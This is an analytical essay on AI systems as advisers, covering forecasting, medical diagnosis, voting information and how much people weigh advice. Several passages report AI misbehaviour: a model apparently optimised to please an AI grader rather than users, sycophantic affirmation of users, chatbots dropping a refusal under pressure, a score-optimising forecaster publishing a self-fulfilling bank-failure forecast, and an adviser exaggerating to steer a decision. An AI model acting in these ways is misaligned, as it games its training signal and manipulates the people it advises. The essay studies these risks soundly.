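Policy advice usually needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. In Shulman's pandemic scenario, the president needs to know how the epidemic would develop if he overruled the agency holding up tests, and how it would develop if he didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

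Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose the chance of a drowning in a town is 2% on calm nights, while on dangerous nights it is 20% if the town stays and 10% if it evacuates. If the mayor evacuates the town only on dangerous nights, an accurate forecast will put the chance of a drowning at 10% when the town evacuates and 2% when it doesn't. A reader who took the difference as the effect of evacuating would conclude that evacuating makes a drowning five times as likely, when it halves the risk on dangerous nights.

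One remedy is for the forecast to account for the danger level and anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. An AI system can work through far more combinations of these factors than a person can, but someone still has to identify the right ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Governments can't replay real decisions this way, so success in the game would be only indirect evidence that causal forecasts work for them.

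Forecasts about AI itself have been worse than those in most other fields. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it then solved one. This is a problem for people who want AI advisers mainly to warn about advanced AI. AI forecasts over several years are also largely untested, because competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

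### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is closer to advice than most forecasting is, because the adviser has to decide what information to gather. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, in the journal *Science*. The system starts with the patient's complaint. According to Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, at each step it can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and it checks costs and its own reasoning before going on.

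Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the doctors worked alone, whereas specialists or medical teams usually handle the hardest cases, so the advantage over a good hospital is probably smaller. UA.News also reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, so most of the skill came from a general model rather than from the panel.

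The exercise used written simulations. When a patient's file lacked an answer, the system that supplied information could generate one, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the uncorrected records had errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would match the reference diagnosis only about 82% of the time, and training on these records would reward a system for repeating those errors.

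The study suggests that AI can do well on problems where it must gather evidence and commit to an explanation. Some policy problems are like this, such as finding the source of an outbreak. But the researchers chose emergency cases that had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. A finance ministry trying to explain slow growth can't be sure that a single correct explanation exists, and the proposed remedy may be as disputed as the cause.

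Where no answer key exists, developers may have another AI system grade the advice. If that grader is imperfect, one would expect training to produce a model that is better at getting high grades than at giving users what they want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes this failure in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than a measurement.

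### Errors in advice to voters

AI advisers also make mistakes on questions with simple, official answers. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

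The rate depended heavily on the chatbot. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case Claude told a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they really were. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said a separate comparison with the ordinary website produced similar results.

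Models did worse in an earlier test. In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). The two tests used different questions and graders, so comparing their results does not give an exact rate of improvement. The 2026 errors show that a system can get an easily checked question wrong if it does not find the current official page. An AI advising a government could forecast wars well and still cite last year's version of a regulation.

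Which party to vote for is a harder question, because the answer depends on the voter's values. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment, run in the final week of a Japanese election, that asked AI models which party each of 36,300 imaginary voters with different regions, genders and political views should support. Changing a voter's position on one issue shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing region or gender shifted them by 0.5 to 7 points. The models evidently responded to policy preferences, as a voter would want.

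But for left-leaning voters, they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Several other parties had similar positions on the tested issues, so matching voters to parties by policy should have spread the recommendations among them. Free Systems repeated the basic experiment with the newest models and reports the same pattern.

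The probable cause is which text was available to the models. Major Japanese newspapers increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while the Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper that is free to read. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked the models to classify web pages, they frequently labelled the party's site as independent journalism. The experiment did not test whether changing the models' sources would change their advice, so this explanation remains an inference.

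Governments would face the same problem wherever interested parties publish more than independent ones. An adviser on pesticide rules might find hundreds of free industry reports and only a few paywalled academic papers. NPR reports that campaigns already write material for chatbots to repeat.

### Answering the question without challenging it

Sometimes the most useful advice is that the decision-maker has asked the wrong question. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes a small test in which its author imagined important situations where people might consult AI, wrote down the advice they hoped the AI would give, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The author often wanted the AI to point out how much was at stake and to ask whether the person should involve more people, gather more information, consider more options or set up a better process. The models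 often went straight into a detailed analysis instead, even when they could have recognised that they lacked the context for a helpful one. They also raised neglected ethical considerations less often than the author wanted.

Suppose the mayor asks which of two evacuation routes is faster. The adviser may compare them correctly but never ask whether the care home has vehicles. Checking the answer for accuracy would not reveal the missing question, which matters more than the choice of route.

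The evidence is thin, because one person set the standard for good advice and Forethought's summary doesn't include a count of the failures. People also disagree about when an adviser should challenge them, and Forethought warns against AI that is annoying or pushes an agenda. Design may be part of the problem. MAI-DxO asks questions before diagnosing because its developers built that step into the procedure, and developers could do something similar for policy advice.

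A user in a hurry could still override such a step. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all five declined at first. After the reporters claimed to have no time to read about the candidates, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list.

Framing can also go wrong in a summary. A journalist at Marketplace, in *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), asked Claude about a California campaign-finance measure. Claude gave plenty of useful information but summed up the measure as a way to give candidates more funding choices, whereas the journalist thought it was really about the influence of big money. There is no answer key for choosing between these descriptions, but a voter could decide differently depending on which one they read.

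### How advice can stay wrong

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error but not a consistent error in one direction. Suppose an adviser estimates how many lives a new levee would save. Each answer has a random error of about 10 lives, plus a constant overestimate of 10 lives because the adviser has read too many reports by levee builders. The typical error of one answer is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 lives. Averaging 100 answers cuts the random error to about 1 life, but the typical error is still √(10² + 1²), or about 10. Repeated averages of 100 answers would also agree closely with one another, and a town council could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

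Consulting several advisers helps only if their errors differ. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, told Marketplace that people should ask a few models the same question and look into any disagreement. This is sensible for registration deadlines, where one chatbot may be wrong and another right. But a left-leaning voter in Japan who tried it would probably have received the same recommendation from every model and felt more confident in it.

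Developers can correct a systematic error in short-term forecasts once outcomes reveal it, but a systematic error in advice on strategy or ethics may last indefinitely. Forethought calls this danger "epistemic misalignment", meaning that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways that nobody detects. The mechanism is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. If developers train advisers to make ethical arguments that readers find convincing, the advisers may become extremely convincing whether or not their arguments are sound. Sycophancy is one known form of this problem.

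Forethought's most extreme example concerns digital minds. If AI advice wrongly persuaded people that certain computer systems were conscious, they might hand over the future to systems that experience nothing. If it wrongly persuaded them that conscious systems were not conscious, they might mistreat an enormous number of conscious beings. Later events would not necessarily reveal either mistake. Using a second AI to check the first does not solve the problem, because the second also needs a standard for judging the answer, and its errors could compound those of the first.

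Researchers can still find some errors without knowing the right answer. The Japanese study exposed the problem by varying one fact about a voter at a time, comparing the recommendations with the parties' positions and examining the sources, none of which required deciding which party anyone should support. Similar tests could show whether an adviser's assessment of a treaty changes when only the name of the country changes. But an adviser could pass every consistency test and still give wrong advice.

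### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that people trust can change the event it predicts. Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance of spreading if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point of risk in a public forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the real chance by half a point. A forecast of 60% would reduce the chance to 30%, and the forecaster would look alarmist. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because it produces a 40% chance. But the 60% forecast does more good because it lowers the risk further, so the most accurate forecast is not the most useful one.

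Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank if the published chance of its failing is below 20%, and withdraw it otherwise. The real chance of failure is 5% if they leave their money in and 98% if they withdraw it. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would then both be accurate, but their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. A system trained only to get the best score would therefore do better by publishing the 98% forecast, even though doing so would make the bank very likely to fail.

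Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before forecasts changing the events they predict became a serious problem, which leaves time to prepare. That seems right for forecasts that change events by influencing the public, but a forecast can also change events if one powerful person believes it. A president who trusts a prediction that a rival will attack may strike first, and nobody would then learn whether the rival would have attacked. A forecast of what would happen if the president did nothing avoids this circularity, but it can't be checked once the president acts.

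## How far people move towards the advice they receive

An AI adviser may predict correctly how many households a flood will displace and still change nothing, because the mayor already has a figure in mind. The weight of advice, or how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

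Suppose the mayor first guesses that 100 households will need shelter, the system estimates 160, and the mayor settles on 124. The weight of advice is (124 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 24 / 60 = 0.4. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1. Values outside this range are possible; for example, a final answer of 94 gives −0.1 because the mayor has moved away from the advice.

The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the mayor first estimates 100, the system estimates 102, and the mayor ends up at 105 for some unrelated reason, the weight is 2.5. If the system also estimates 100, the formula divides by zero and gives no weight, even though the agreement may have made the mayor much more confident.

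### The cost of overweighting one's own judgement

In the standard experiment, participants estimate a quantity, such as the number of calories in an orange, then see someone else's estimate and give a final answer. They typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting, meaning that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) described the same tendency in their review of the research, *Advice taking and decision-making*. *Seeking advice* calls it the most consistent finding about how people revise their judgements.

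Whether 30% is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the mayor's typical error is *a* (say, 10 households), the adviser's is *b*, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight of advice is then *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight of advice | Typical final error at the best weight | Typical final error at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
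| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

When the adviser and the person being advised are equally accurate, moving 30% of the way towards the advice gives most of the possible improvement. People who overweight their own judgement lose a lot of accuracy when the adviser is much better than they are, which is the situation supporters of AI advisers hope for. *Context of advice* points out that in experiments with expert advisers, even a participant who moves halfway gives the advice too little weight, because the expert's estimates are more accurate on average.

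The accuracy lost by underweighting advice also grows with the number of advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If the mayor has eight independent advisers, each as accurate as the mayor, an equal average of all nine estimates has a typical error of 3.3 households. If the mayor gives the eight advisers a combined weight of only 0.3, the typical error is 7.1, about the same as from averaging equally with one adviser.

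The average weight on advice can be 0.3 even if nobody moves 30% of the way. According to *Seeking advice*, people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. If four people in ten ignore the advice and the other six move halfway towards it, the average is 0.3. The remedy would be to get the four to consider the advice, since the other six already use it sensibly.

### An experiment with pension portfolios

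Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied a decision that depends partly on taste. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. All of them bore the investment risk of their real workplace pensions. Each received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

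After choosing a portfolio, each participant saw a recommendation from an unnamed AI system and could choose again. Half saw GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio, which put 30% of the money into one very risky product. The other half saw GPT-4o's cautious portfolio, which put 5% into that product. Both models had worked from the same table of returns and risks.

In the simpler design, people might change their answers merely because they have had a second look. Comparing two groups given different recommendations solves this problem, because a second look alone would move both groups in similar ways. The difference between the groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%. Participants hardly responded to the recommendation they hadn't seen.

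Choi and colleagues also calculated a weight of advice for each person. Because each choice consisted of eleven percentages instead of one number, they counted only movement in the direction of the recommendation. Suppose someone starts with everything in product A, receives advice to move half into B, and ends with 75% in A, 15% in B and 10% in C. The advised changes are −50, +50 and 0, and the actual changes are −25, +15 and +10. Multiplying each advised change by the matching actual change and adding the results gives 2,000. Dividing this by the sum of the squared advised changes, 50² + 50² = 5,000, gives a weight of 0.4.

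About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. Participants who made changes put an average weight of 0.51 on the advice. Counting those who changed nothing as 0 lowers the average to 0.41, so part of the shortfall came from people who made no changes.

People might not have done better by moving further towards the advice. Receiving the aggressive recommendation instead of the cautious one raised the expected yearly return of people's final portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and their volatility by 2.1 points. It had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return above that of a safe investment per unit of risk. For 41% of participants, the first portfolio already had a Sharpe ratio at least as high as the recommendation's. Keeping some weight on their own judgement also made people's final portfolios depend less on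 which model happened to advise them.

### Why people hold on to their first answer

One proposed explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's. If this is the main cause, explaining the advice should increase its weight. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants a short rationale with the recommendation. With a rationale, 41% of the difference between recommendations reached people's portfolios, compared with 32% without one, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest effect of explanations. A paragraph from an AI system may also be a poor substitute for reasons that people have worked out themselves.

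Overconfidence has somewhat better support. In the pension study, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this closed about 14% of the gap between their portfolio and the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. However, they reported this belief after making their final choice, so some may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

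The effort of considering advice may also affect how far people move towards it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on all but a random subset. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

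People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the AI's advice as they made more decisions. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, they accepted more of the advice it did give, and the decline was smaller. This tended to have the opposite effect on people who felt less knowledgeable. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the burden of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgement. Overconfidence alone would not explain why occasionally giving no advice helped. An official who receives a recommendation on every file might likewise start to ignore good ones because there are so many.

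People may also overweight their own judgement because it is a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but points out that trusting too much outside the experiments can do them serious harm. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation seems easier to lose than to gain.

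Caution explains only part of how people use advice, because they sometimes take it without expecting it to improve their accuracy. *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) found that people took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, which is consistent with caution. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. The paper also includes sharing responsibility among the reasons for taking advice. A mayor might therefore give an AI system's recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants, to avoid facing the blame alone.

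### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research appears to disagree on whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow the same advice if it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that people often have more confidence in algorithmic advice despite knowing little about how the algorithm works.

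Both findings can be true, because the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described begins when people see an error. Suppose an AI adviser is right nine times in ten, and the mayor will stop using it after its first visible mistake. The chance that the mayor abandons it within ten uses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A human adviser who is right eight times in ten will usually make a mistake sooner, so the mayor will end up with the worse adviser only if the mayor forgives people more readily than machines.

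Aversion also depends on the task and on who makes the final decision. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) notes that Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more aversion on subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that resistance declines when people keep some control over the final decision. This favours AI advisers, because by definition they leave the decision to a person.

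A recent meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, proposes a rule for when each response appears. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. Otherwise they prefer humans. MIT Sloan says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. By this rule, a mayor might welcome an AI forecast of the river level but resist its advice on which neighbourhood to protect first, believing that an outsider can't understand the town.

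Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI. They found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to AI would be more favourable than a random person responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They also concluded that the resistance varies greatly with context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The general claim that people distrust AI advice and much of the evidence for it are therefore out of date.

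### The City Manager Game

Preferring one kind of adviser is different from giving its advice more weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how much weight people gave to advice from three kinds of adviser, using an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw an adviser's number and then made a final forecast. The game presented the adviser as the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

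| Adviser | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The fitted weight is the single number that best accounts for everyone's final forecasts. The organisation's AI ranks first by fitted weight, but the human expert ranks first when each person's own weights are averaged. The rankings differ because the fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. If a player ignores advice 10 units away and moves 60% of the way towards advice 100 units away, the average of the two weights is 0.3, but the fitted weight is 0.6 × 100² / (100² + 10²), or about 0.59.

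Neither ranking shows that people trust one kind of adviser more. The intervals around the fitted weights overlap heavily, and the differences between the individual averages are small enough to be due to chance. Each adviser also appeared with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the tasks could account for any difference. The results suggest that players moved a larger fraction of the way towards advice that was further from their own forecast. This is encouraging for advice that contradicts what people think, although few people have a reason to defend their first guess about grant applications.

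When both AI systems gave advice, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the organisation's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the player's first forecast. The two AIs together received a weight of 0.65, the same as the organisation's AI had received alone. Yaniv similarly reported that extra opinions add little to the total weight people give to advice. If this pattern holds, officials who consult a second AI may mostly shift weight to it from the first AI, rather than from their own judgement.

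These weights all apply to advice that people have seen. In ten other rounds, players could see the personal AI's advice only by typing a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters. When it had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds, they obtained it in 19.6%, partly because more than half of the attempts failed. Boredom may also have contributed to the decline, because the codes became harder in the same order for everyone. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained the advice in these rounds. If advice has a weight of 0.55 when people see it, obtaining it half the time cuts its average influence to about 0.28.

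An adviser who knows that people will move only part of the way could exaggerate to compensate. If the mayor's first estimate is 100, the right answer is 160 and the expected weight is 0.4, recommending 100 + 60 / 0.4 = 250 would bring the mayor to 160. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a related policy, in which the organisation's AI erred by as much as the personal AI but in the opposite direction, so averaging the two recommendations would have given the right answer.

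The average error was 24.9 under this policy and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The errors did not cancel partly because players still gave some weight to their own first forecast. The policy also used the correct answers, which a real adviser would not have. Exaggeration is risky too. A mayor who trusted the system completely would prepare for 250 households, and one who discovered the exaggeration would probably trust the system less next time.

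### What people say they did after talking to a chatbot

In these experiments the advice was a fixed set of numbers. A chatbot can also answer questions, give reasons and change its recommendation during the conversation. The results of two studies seem to conflict on how much such conversations influence people.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among those who had discussed a personal issue, giving the model personal information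 about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Following the advice brought no lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than the controls, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. People who reported following the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of controls who followed tips about their hobbies. People who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

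In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a choice involving real money. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with an OpenAI chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

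Participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.35 out of 7, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also rated the AI advisers as more rational and their advice as more convincing, by similar margins. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the rule that people resist AI when a decision seems personal, unless a chatbot no longer seems impersonal when it responds to what people tell it.

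Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, because the results are compatible with anything from AI advice lowering donations by roughly £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. But there is no sign that the AI advisers' far better ratings gave them more influence.

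### Why the two studies differ

Part of the contrast may come from self-report, because Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed the advice, and participants may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. The control group is a useful check on this, since nearly 60% of them also said yes. Their conversations also contained advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the gap of 16 percentage points is between two kinds of conversation that both included advice, not between advice and no advice.

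People's reports of how much advice changed their minds can differ from their behaviour. In a study by Maier and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI reported a slightly larger change of mind than people who had talked to a human, but the two groups donated similar amounts.

A yes-or-no question about following advice also counts people who already intended to do what the chatbot recommended. Participants in the trial were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that prior intentions don't fully explain how many people said they followed the advice. But the trial did not vary how surprising the advice was, so the link between surprise and following advice is only a correlation.

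Differences in stakes could also matter, because saying yes in a survey costs nothing, while a donation could cost a lottery winner up to £97. But Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between stakes and following advice. People reported following advice more than 60% of the time even when it was high-stakes, which the study defined as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

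A more relevant difference may be who benefits. Advice about health or careers usually benefits the person who receives it, but following advice to donate means giving something up. A government is in the donor's position when an adviser recommends spending money now to protect people elsewhere or in the future.

Another possible explanation is that the adviser accommodates the user. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

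Advice has less effect when the adviser accommodates what the person already plans to do, even if the person gives the advice the same weight. Suppose someone plans to donate £27 and gives advice a weight of 0.4. A recommendation of £97 would raise the donation by £28, but a recommendation of £37 would raise it by only £4. If the adviser endorsed the £27, the donation would not change, and the person could truthfully say they had followed the advice.

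It is less clear that accommodation explains the high rate of following in the UK trial. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall relationship between the model's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery to more following. Accommodation is a stronger explanation for the donation study, because fixed advice can change behaviour when money is at stake. The recommendations in the pension study did so, and Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which written advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. A direct test would be to randomly assign the chatbot to argue for either £20 or £80 throughout the conversation, then measure how much of the £60 difference appeared in people's donations.

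## Why people with a correct adviser still get the answer wrong

People can do badly with an adviser that has the right answer, even when they are willing to listen. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

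When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who did not use these models, chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

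### How the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So in roughly a quarter of conversations, the model did not name a relevant condition that it could have named. In at least half of the conversations where the model did name one, the person's final answer contained no relevant condition.

One reason the answer didn't come up is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a paper on training models to ask questions, attributes such omissions to the curse of knowledge, in which people assume the model has context it doesn't. Patients may also not know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them.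 Some users narrowed the conversation further with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the one who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

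People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Similarly, in a small test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave clearly different ratings to medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

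Developers could easily miss these problems in testing. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on each scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. An emergency office that tested its flood adviser on simulated mayors might likewise learn little about how a real mayor would use it.

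### Whether newer models would help

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said current models are significantly better at answering health questions. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could close very little of the gap. To close more of it, a newer model would have to get better information from people or make its answer harder to overlook.

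The evidence on whether newer models do this is indirect. One of the study's co-authors writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested fourteen models, which scored an average of 26.4 points lower when they had to interview a simulated patient than when they only had to consult medical records. Some newer systems also give poor advice even when the user makes no mistake. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. The Oxford team behind the original experiment plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

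Having the chatbot lead the conversation seems to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate. Versions that chose their own questions did about as well as those that followed the standard questions taught in medical training.

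This addresses only the problem of missing information. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses but did not score what people concluded from it. In the Oxford experiment, people often ignored a correct suggestion on a much shorter list.

### The students who did better than the model

GPT-4o was far more useful in a trial with medical students. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, asked 68 students to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease. Students who used GPT-4o alongside ordinary resources put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who used only ordinary resources. The GPT-4o group also did better than the model itself, whose first suggestion was correct in 71.6% of cases.

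The trial used the same model as the Oxford experiment and also relied on written cases, but differed in other ways. The students had to paste in the complete case with a standard prompt, and the researchers made them do it again if they left anything out, so the model had all the information in the case. The model then had to return five possible diagnoses, each with an estimated likelihood and a short explanation. The students also knew enough medicine to question the answer, and had already attempted each case without the model. The trial can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

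The students answered 79 of 102 questions correctly, while the model's first suggestion was correct for 73. The students rejected correct advice and ended up wrong 8 times, which left 65 right answers. The other 14 must have come from the 29 cases where the model's first suggestion was wrong, so the students gained 6 answers overall by disagreeing with it.

The students sometimes accepted the model's errors. In one case, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students with access to the model diagnosed it correctly before consulting it. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and after seeing its advice only 52.9% of the students gave the correct diagnosis. The trial's overall benefit came from the other two cases, where the model was more reliable.

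### A formula for accuracy with advice

These trials mix several problems. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) isolate what happens once a person has seen the advice and has to accept or reject it. They reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

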